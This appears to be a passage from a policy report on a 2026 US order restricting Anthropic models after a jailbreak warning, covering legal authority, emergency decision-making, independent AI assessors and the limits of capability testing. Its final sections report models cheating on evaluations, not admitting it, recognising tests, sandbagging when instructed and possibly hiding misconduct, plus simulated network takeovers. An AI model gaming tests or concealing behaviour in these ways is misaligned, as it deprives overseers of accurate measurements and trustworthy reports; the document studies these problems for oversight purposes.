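The law requires a judgement about risk, but no particular test. Under the regulation on military-intelligence users, BIS must conclude that the risk of diversion is unacceptable, but it does not have to measure how often a jailbreak works, apply a capability threshold or compare the model with others. Mayer Brown thinks the model's reported hacking abilities give that conclusion some factual basis. Those abilities would support keeping the model from Chinese or Russian intelligence, but would not as clearly support keeping it from civilians in friendly countries such as Canada.

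The section on emerging technologies is more demanding. Before the government identifies such a technology, an interagency process must consider how far other countries have developed it and whether controls would work, and the public must have a chance to comment. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an assessment of marginal uplift. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, why he could bypass it. Kessler later said that is-informed letters do not need the interagency approval used for licences, but that does not settle what the emerging-technology section requires.

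Judges have limited power to examine any of this. The Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, in which a court can set aside a decision that the evidence does not reasonably support. A company can still claim that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the export blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company had not shown that the department violated a clear and mandatory limit in the Act. Arguing that officials misunderstood a jailbreak report would not meet that standard.

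Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, argued instead that the order went beyond the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which may make the case moot, though he kept the right to reimpose them. A court could rule for either side on the meaning of "export" without considering whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

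Judges have looked more closely at the evidence in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record for labelling the company a supply chain risk "slim". That case involves different legal powers, but it shows why access to the record matters, since a judge can only notice that the evidence is thin if the government has to produce it.

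Another possible challenge is based on the First Amendment. In the 1990s EFF, a digital rights group, fought export controls on encryption and helped establish that computer code can be protected speech. EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises similar concerns. The precedent only partly fits, because those disputes involved people who wanted to publish code, while Anthropic keeps Fable 5's code and weights private and sells access to the running model. The model's answers are much more like speech, but the government would say it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers.

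A retaliation claim would depend less on whether a model is speech. EFF argues that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for publicly resisting its demands over military use of the company's models. If Anthropic could prove that the June directive had the same purpose, the directive could be unconstitutional even if export law covered remote access. But Anthropic would need evidence of the officials' motives, and the government could cite Amazon's warning as a separate reason for acting.

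### When acting first is the better bet

Suppose that officials receive a warning and need d days to test it. Shutting the model down costs S a day in lost work and income. If the danger is real, leaving the model available costs h a day in expected damage, and officials put the probability that it is real at p. The two choices then cost, on average:

shut down first = S × d

wait for the test = p × h × d

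Both amounts are proportional to d, so d cancels out, and shutting down first is better when p × h exceeds S. If S is $20 million and h is $1 billion, the threshold for p is 2%. Officials who thought there was a 10% chance that Amazon had exposed a real danger would therefore be right to act, even though they would expect to find no real danger in nine out of ten such cases.

The best argument for acting before the tests are in is that even a small chance of danger can justify a shutdown, if the expected harm is greater than the harm from shutting the model down. But an official who shut down models with exactly a 2% chance of being dangerous would, on average, shut down 49 harmless models for every dangerous one, and each of those 49 shutdowns would look foolish afterwards.

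Testing capacity affects how much those mistakes cost. A shutdown costs $40 million if the test takes two days and $360 million if it takes 18, so 49 false alarms would cost just under $2 billion with the faster test and more than $17 billion with the slower one. A government that claims the right to act on weak evidence therefore has a strong reason to pay for quick tests.

The calculation leaves out harms that last after the model is available again. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own technology. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned in Nolan's report that AI companies might become less open with the government.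 A government that shuts models down too readily could then receive fewer warnings.

Suppose each shutdown also costs a fixed $500 million in lost trust, however long it lasts. The length of the test now affects the decision as well:

| | Two-day test | 18-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of shutting down first, without lost trust | $40 million | $360 million |
| Cost of waiting if p is 10% | $200 million | $1.8 billion |
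| Threshold for p, without lost trust | 2% | 2% |
| Threshold for p, with lost trust | 27% | about 5% |

At a probability of 10%, officials with the slow test should still shut the model down, but those with the fast test should wait. The fast test limits the exposure to two days, and avoiding that exposure is not worth the lasting damage of a shutdown. Better testing can thus make officials less inclined to act before the results are in, as well as making their mistakes less harmful.

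These figures assume that the test is accurate. Suppose instead that the two-day test misses one real danger in five but never raises a false alarm, and p is 10%. The model will pass in 92 cases out of 100, and in 2 of those it will be dangerous. The probability of danger after a pass is therefore 2/92, or about 2.2%, still slightly above the original 2% threshold. Officials who trusted the pass would restore a model that, by the same calculation, should stay offline.

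The result also depends on h, for which nobody had a reliable figure in June. If attackers could get nearly the same help from other models, shutting down Fable 5 would prevent little damage. With h at $10 million a day instead of $1 billion, the shutdown would cost more than it saved even if the danger were certain. The argument for acting first works only if officials have more than an alarming phone call as a reason to think the model adds a great deal of harm.

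Finally, officials usually have more than two choices. They could have asked Anthropic to switch off Fable 5's coding functions or limit new accounts while they tested the jailbreak. Either measure might have removed much of the risk with far less disruption, although there is no public record of whether anyone proposed them.

### Secrecy, selective enforcement and allies

Many who accept that the government may need emergency powers criticize how it used them. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public learned of the order from Anthropic and that nobody could have foreseen it. If a standard is unpublished, companies cannot follow it and outsiders cannot check whether officials applied it correctly.

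Security officials can reply that publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold Amazon's prompts but a poor one to withhold the letter, which did not describe the jailbreak. Reporters published the letter within days without revealing the technique. The department could have released its legal grounds and the conditions for lifting the order while keeping the technique secret. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could later publish a general control in a temporary category of its list, once it has identified which technical features concern it. Other developers would then know whether the control applied to them.

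The administration also left similar models alone. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch off an American company's model whenever someone reports a flaw. An official answered that only Mythos had crossed the relevant level of capability. Another, practical defence is that an emergency order has to deal with the model in the warning, and that officials could not test every rival that afternoon.

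This defence weakens with time. Amazon's chief executive had told Treasury Secretary Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, so officials had reason to examine the others once the first model was offline. Their later request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 suggests some consistency, but that request concerned an unreleased model, and they never ordered OpenAI to withdraw one already in use.

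Allied countries lost access along with everyone else, and several of their politicians took this as a warning about depending on American technology. According to Nolan, former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the episode a "wake-up call". The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded to the order by criticising Britain for putting safety regulation ahead of building AI capacity.

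Just Security reports that some allies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. It also notes an inconsistency in the US position. A week before the order, a White House memo had said that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on, but the administration then made Anthropic cut off allied governments. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground.

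Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, or a disproportionate response to one, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. Americans lost the models too, which supports his view. Exempting allies would also have done little good for Fable 5 while Anthropic could not verify users' nationality. But Mythos 5's users were known organisations, so Lutnick could have exempted trusted allied agencies by name. When he began making exemptions on 26 June, the reported list consisted of US institutions.

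Secrecy makes it hard to tell a justified order from a mistaken or vindictive one. Outsiders would have seen the same short letter whether officials had alarming intelligence, had misread Amazon's report or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to suspicion about the motive by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Warner and the former White House adviser Dean Ball both pointed out that the order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's willingness to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

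The best reply is that people with security clearances can check secret evidence without publishing it. In their letter of 18 June, the four House members asked Lutnick which offices and outside evaluators had prepared the technical evidence, and proposed a classified meeting if necessary. Such a review could have taken place after the models were offline, so it would not have prevented officials from acting quickly. The members asked for an answer by 26 June, but at the July hearing other lawmakers were still asking Kessler what the order had been based on.

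## The view that outside assessors should do the testing

On 12 June officials had to weigh Amazon's report against Anthropic's reply, and both companies had money at stake. Supporters of outside assessment want to add an organisation with its own experts and continuing access to the model that belongs to neither the developer nor the government. Just Security notes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in his essay of 10 June.

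### Why the government might hand over the work

Much of the argument is about pay, because people who can find weaknesses in a frontier model can usually earn far more at a developer than in the civil service. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The bill's sponsors presumably doubt that normal salaries would attract these experts.

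Testing also takes computing power. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of GPU time in one exercise attacking GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost $1.75 million, more than a tenth of CAISI's annual budget.

Private assessors may also be quicker. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". It offers no evidence for this, but a company can hire a specialist without going through civil service procedures. An assessor that already knew the model could start checking a reported jailbreak the same day.

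Outside assessors would also be harder to silence. White House officials stopped CAISI from publishing by issuing an instruction, but they would have more trouble stopping a private organisation with a legal duty to report.

Britain is the main counterexample, since UK AISI's record suggests that a government can have this capacity if it pays for it. Outside assessors are also few, and they would need the same scarce engineers and expensive chips as a government would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal, objects that nobody has yet built the assessor institutions or measurement methods the proposal depends on.

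### How the designs would work

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out a version of Amodei's idea. Large developers would test their own models for four kinds of catastrophic risk and engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff, then publish a review, stating where it disagreed. A government agency could use these documents to seek fines, block further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

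Anthropic also suggests an optional rule that would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. One listed violation is a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Under this rule, Lutnick could not have restricted Fable 5 based only on Amazon's report and the NSA's opinion. The outside evaluator would in effect decide when the government could intervene.

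The draft Great American AI Act relies on independent verification organizations, private bodies that CAISI would license. Large developers would have to hire one to check whether they followed their own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) says these reviews would happen every six months. Transformer points out that the draft would not require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations.

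In July the sponsors introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as part of the same framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for licensed assessors only at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A new under secretary of commerce, rather than CAISI, would license the assessors.

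Each report would go to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the assessor another seven to say whether that was adequate. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and he could then suspend the model. A company that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommended repair, though it lets the department write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The bill was still in committee as of September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

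In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes instead that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres as assessors. Under EO 14409, the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capability and decides which models meet it, and Liu objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. The research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work for government sponsors under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

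The centres already have technical staff and secure facilities, so they could handle secrets that a commercial auditor could not. They would be independent of developers, but not of the government. Their sponsor, the Defense Department, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic might not regard an assessor that the department selected and paid as neutral.

Evaluators can also work inside a company. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Such evaluators could follow a model's development instead of first seeing the model shortly before release. But the Associated Press reports that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and forgo their evaluations, and the auditors promised under the voluntary White House Accord may be in a similar position.

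*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Under the act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

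The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company has published a safety framework and followed it. A company whose framework demands little could pass without showing that its model was safe. The company could also make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. State officials would receive a redacted report.

California's two laws, both signed in September 2026, create the conditions for a market in AI audits but do not require anyone to buy an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which a state agency sets requirements for verification organizations' expertise, methods and independence, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports.

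| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who can withhold access | Must anyone act on the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, or a pooled or government fund | The developer; an agency might assign one at random in important cases | The developer, at the risk of a penalty | No, but an agency could seek fines or a block |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, by implication | The developer, among licensed organizations | The developer, within reasonable limits | No, though prosecutors could pursue violations of the act |
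| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The developer, by implication | The developer, among licensed organizations | The developer, within narrow limits that the assessor must report | The developer must reply; the commerce secretary may suspend the model |
| Federally funded centres | The Defense Department | The Defense Department | The developer, because early access is voluntary | Agencies decide whether a model is covered, but cannot block it under EO 14409 |
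| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | The developer | The developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer must give necessary access but can restrict copying and notes | The developer must follow its own framework, not the auditor's advice |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Presumably whoever orders the assessment | Presumably whoever orders it | The developer | No |

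The developer chooses its own assessor in most of these designs. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

Experimental evidence from another field supports that remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, reports on a two-year trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Where factories chose and paid their auditors as usual, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their emissions.

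The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model. But the result is a good reason to doubt that a ban on fees tied to results, like the one in Illinois, is enough. An auditor who wants to be hired again has an incentive to please the client even if the fee is fixed.

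An assessor already working with Anthropic could have run the missing comparison on the afternoon of 12 June. But officials reportedly held Anthropic's choice of Katie Moussouris against the company, and they might also have distrusted a firm it had hired. They would have had less reason to distrust an assessor the government had assigned.

### What an interested adviser can credibly convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who wants a somewhat different decision. In their model, the expert knows the truth and faces no direct penalty for what he says, and the decision-maker cannot check his claims.

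Suppose a model's danger is a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An official chooses a level of restriction y and wants it to equal x. Her adviser prefers slightly more restriction, y = x + 0.1, so his bias is 0.1. Each of them loses the square of the distance between y and the level they wanted.

He cannot credibly tell her the exact number. If she believed him, he would say 0.5 when the truth was 0.4 and get the restriction he wanted. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

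He can still credibly say "low" or "high". Let a be the dividing point between them. If he says "low", she knows that x lies between 0 and a, and her best choice is the midpoint, a/2. If he says "high", it is (1 + a)/2. For the two words to keep their meaning, an adviser who sees x exactly at a must be indifferent between them, so his preferred level, a + 0.1, must be equally far from both choices:

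(a + 0.1) − a/2 = (1 + a)/2 − (a + 0.1)

The solution is a = 0.3. The official sets the restriction at 0.15 when she hears "low" and 0.65 when she hears "high". At the dividing point the adviser wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both settings.

He cannot make a third message credible. The same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small L is. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two messages cannot be credible, and the official learns nothing.

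An adviser who favours restriction is therefore more informative when he reports "low" danger than when he reports "high", because "low" covers less than a third of the range. For a developer that wants 0.1 less restriction than the official, the dividing point is 0.7, so "high" is the more informative report because it covers only the top 30%.

Developers' commercial interests help explain how officials treated Anthropic. A developer's warning that its own model is dangerous usually goes against its commercial interest, so it deserves attention. Its claim that a jailbreak is minor is weaker evidence, because it has a reason to say so even when the danger is serious. Officials who gave more weight to Anthropic's warnings about Mythos than to its reassurance about the bypass were therefore being sensible, even if the reassurance was true. This reasoning is weaker if the warnings themselves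 served the company, for example by advertising how capable the model was.

A warning from Amazon is harder to interpret because Amazon's interests conflict. It invests in Anthropic and hosts much of that company's computing, so it gains when Fable 5 stays online, but it also develops its own models, so it may gain when Fable 5 goes offline. If officials knew that the competitor's interest was stronger by 0.1, a warning would mean only that x was above 0.3, but if they knew that the investor's interest was stronger by 0.1, the same warning would mean that x was above 0.7. They may not have known which interest was stronger.

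Amazon also supplied evidence that others could check, since anyone with access to Fable 5 could repeat Amazon's prompts and see what the model produced. The theory therefore applies to Amazon's opinion of how serious the bypass was, and to its choice of what to test and report, but not to the recorded results. Skilled government staff could check those results and extend the tests, so the government would depend less on Amazon's motives.

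The same example also supports delegation. The official's average loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with the two messages. If she lets the adviser decide, his decision is always off by 0.1, so her loss is 0.01. A slightly biased adviser makes better decisions than an unbiased official who can learn only "low" or "high" from him. But if his bias is 0.3, her loss from letting him decide is 0.09, which is more than the 0.083 she would lose by deciding without advice. Delegation works only while the adviser's interests stay close to the public's, and the government needs some way to tell when they do not.

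### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

The Institute for Security and Technology compares Anthropic's proposal to the system at the FAA, the aviation regulator, which has delegated certification work for decades. Boeing employees check much of the company's own engineering on the FAA's behalf. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

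He was testifying after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and gave it more power to move the tail.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of this change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the agency had not made it a priority.

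The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel thought the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a closer examination if they had fully understood the system. About 1,500 Boeing employees did work that the FAA had delegated to the company, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 staff. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of these employees.

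*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, describes what the FAA missed. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it.

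These inquiries do not show that delegation always fails. A special committee that advised the transportation secretary in 2020 judged the certification system effective and supported keeping delegation, and American aviation had been very safe for years under the same arrangement. More FAA engineers would not have solved everything, since the House report describes managers overruling the agency's own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. In the MCAS case, however, the FAA had delegated so much that the engineers who needed to question the design did not know enough to do so.

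### Where the comparison fails

Boeing's delegates were its own employees, while most of the AI proposals require an assessor with no financial interest in the developer. The 737 MAX case therefore resembles developers reporting on themselves more than it resembles assessment by the FRONTIER Act's licensed organizations. Evaluators embedded in companies fall between the two, depending on who pays them and who can remove them.

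Boeing's delegates also worked with detailed federal rules and test methods that engineers had refined over decades. Under the FRONTIER Act, an organization applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same AI model without either breaking a rule.

The FAA had five years to certify the 737 MAX, from Boeing's application in 2012 to approval in 2017, while participating AI developers give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. AI models, unlike aircraft, also have users who search every day for new ways to make them fail, so an assessor may correctly find a safeguard strong and learn of a new jailbreak the next day.

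The FRONTIER Act would have the government revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned of the problem. That threat will have little effect if nobody can trace the harm to a model. Investigators can usually recover the flight recorders after a plane crash and establish the cause, but after a cyberattack they may never learn which model helped the attacker, or whether any did.

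AI is easier to supervise than aviation in one respect. A second team can run the same test on the same model with some computing time and a few days' work, while repeating a test on an aircraft can require building another one.

### How much skill the government must keep

Because AI tests are easy to repeat, the government could check a sample of them. Suppose its staff rerun one report in five, chosen at random, and always notice when an assessor has softened its findings. An assessor that wrote two reports a year and softened all of them would be caught at least once in three years with a probability of

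1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

That could be a strong deterrent if the assessor stood to lose its licence. The government would save working hours and computing power by doing only a fifth of the testing, but it would still need staff with every skill that the tests require.

The government would also need technical expertise before any testing began. To license an assessor under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate, including the benchmarks. An official who could not tell a demanding test from an easy one could not make that judgment. Expert panels could advise, but many of the available experts work for developers or hope to, and the official would need some technical knowledge to see where their interests affected their advice.

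*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, envisages handing testing to private assessors only gradually, if a healthy market develops, with the government approving them and keeping the power to act when they fail. That order makes sense because officials who have run the tests themselves are better placed to supervise others. Anthropic similarly says that, ideally, a government agency would be able to do everything the independent evaluator does. If the government delegates first, the assessors may hire the people it needs to oversee them.

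Emergencies are the hardest case, because the government may have to act on a warning that its assessor disputes or has not yet examined. The FRONTIER Act would require an emergency order to describe how the danger arises and what would end the restriction, which the June letter did not do. The commerce secretary would also have to include a technical assessment, but could omit this if he had not yet published methods for making one. He would have to consult the under secretary for AI security, but would not need her agreement.

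## How far tests can settle whether a model is dangerous

Everyone in the dispute over the June directive relies on tests in some way. The critics think a quick comparison of models would have exposed the officials' mistake, while people who would act first expect tests to show them when they can stop. A law that lets an outside assessor trigger an emergency order assumes that another competent team would get much the same result. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 show fairly well which of these expectations are realistic.

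### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, is a well-documented example. The institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it work alone. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The testers counted the steps the model completed and checked the records for signs that it had broken the rules of the exercise.

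Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had done this before. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In the seven attempts that fell short, it averaged about 18 steps.

Anthropic later supplied a newer version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for that version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

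| Model | Complete takeovers | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The limits of the interval for 3 successes in 10 are the success rates at which that result starts to look implausible:

chance of 3 or more successes if the true rate is 6.7% ≈ 2.5%

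chance of 3 or fewer successes if the true rate is 65.2% ≈ 2.5%

The result therefore fits a model that takes over the network once in 15 attempts, and also one that does so nearly two times out of three. To know a rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points either way, the testers would need roughly

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81 attempts

At 100 million tokens each, that is up to 8 billion tokens for one model on one network.

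Ten attempts are also too few to rank the models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The newer version's results on UK AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, are better evidence that it had improved. It completed that network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done that before.

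For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters. One genuine takeover proves that the model can do it, and an attacker can try again after failing. Even at a success rate of 6.7%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures.

The Last Ones tests whether a model can attack a simulated computer network. The network has no active defenders to notice an attack and lacks much of the security software that companies use. The model is not penalized for setting off alerts, and it starts with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

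RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. But RAND found one way a clean simulation may be harder to attack than a real network. In its tests, one model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. A company that has only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in could therefore be easier to attack than a fresh copy of its network.

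A failed test can also mislead. Cooling Tower is meant to test whether a model can attack industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that lead to the equipment, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

### Effort, short tasks and scoring

A model's score depends heavily on how many tokens the testers let it use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this with an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on UK AISI's short hacking exercises, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so even a careful team that stopped every attempt at 10 million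 would have recorded no takeovers.

Letting a model use more tokens raises its scores a lot on some tests and barely at all on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. In advanced mathematics, ten times as many tokens raised scores by about 12 points, though on only 12 problems. On medical questions, more than 600 times as many tokens added 0.3 points. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores were lower bounds on what they could do.

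Test scores also depend on the feedback a model gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models resubmit answers raised their scores by 25 points when the testers said whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out whether an attempt worked, so the higher figure is probably the better guide for hacking.

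An official reading a score therefore needs to know what kind of attacker the test represents. A low token limit may be realistic for an amateur, but a foreign intelligence service could use far more than 50 million tokens. The gap between scores at low and high limits is also growing, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. UK AISI found that the trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60% steeper when measured with the higher limit.

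Some of the tasks are also too easy for the newest models. In May 2026, UK AISI had only six short hacking exercises that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved the sixth too.

When a model passes every task, testers know only that its ability is above the level of the hardest one. UK AISI keeps the low limit partly so that models still fail sometimes, because it cannot calculate a time horizon if they never do. The lack of longer tasks also weakens the 14-hour estimate, which is an extrapolation because the longest exercise in the set takes 12 hours.

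The way testers score an attempt can matter even more than its budget. On 26 June, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first group of companies, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published its evaluation of Sol, the most capable version. Sol had often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test or used methods the task prohibited. METR estimated the length of software task Sol could complete half the time, and treated the cheating in three ways:

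| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, on the lowest estimate, Sol was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Mythos. The highest estimate is 24 times as long. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

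METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says their review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An official deciding whether to hold back GPT-5.6 would therefore have had an outside expert's judgement that rested partly on the developer's own numbers.

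### Checking how the model got its answer

METR could tell cheating from success because it examined the steps the model took. Many tests check only the result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists would miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating in its hacking tests had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* put the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. UK AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that may miss some, so the true rates may be higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. When asked afterwards,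 the models did not reliably admit to cheating.

When CAISI searched the records of its own agent tests, it also found cases where the model had come across the solution or exploited the scoring. Unless someone notices, both make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI says staff read the records behind all its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated them. The institute warns that pressure to deliver results quickly may leave too little time for this reading.

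Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation it was in. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, although staff had tried to hide this.

Neither case shows that the model changed its score, but UK AISI's first trends report found that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when instructed to. METR similarly worries that a later model could seem well behaved because it had learned to avoid detection. It is less worried by Sol's open misconduct, which it considers somewhat reassuring because OpenAI caught it. METR says tests before release cannot rule out hidden misconduct, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

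### Why safeguards are harder to test

If a model fails a capability test, the testers can allow more effort and see whether the score keeps rising. If the score stops rising over a wide range of effort, they have some reason to think they have found the model's limit, at least for that method.

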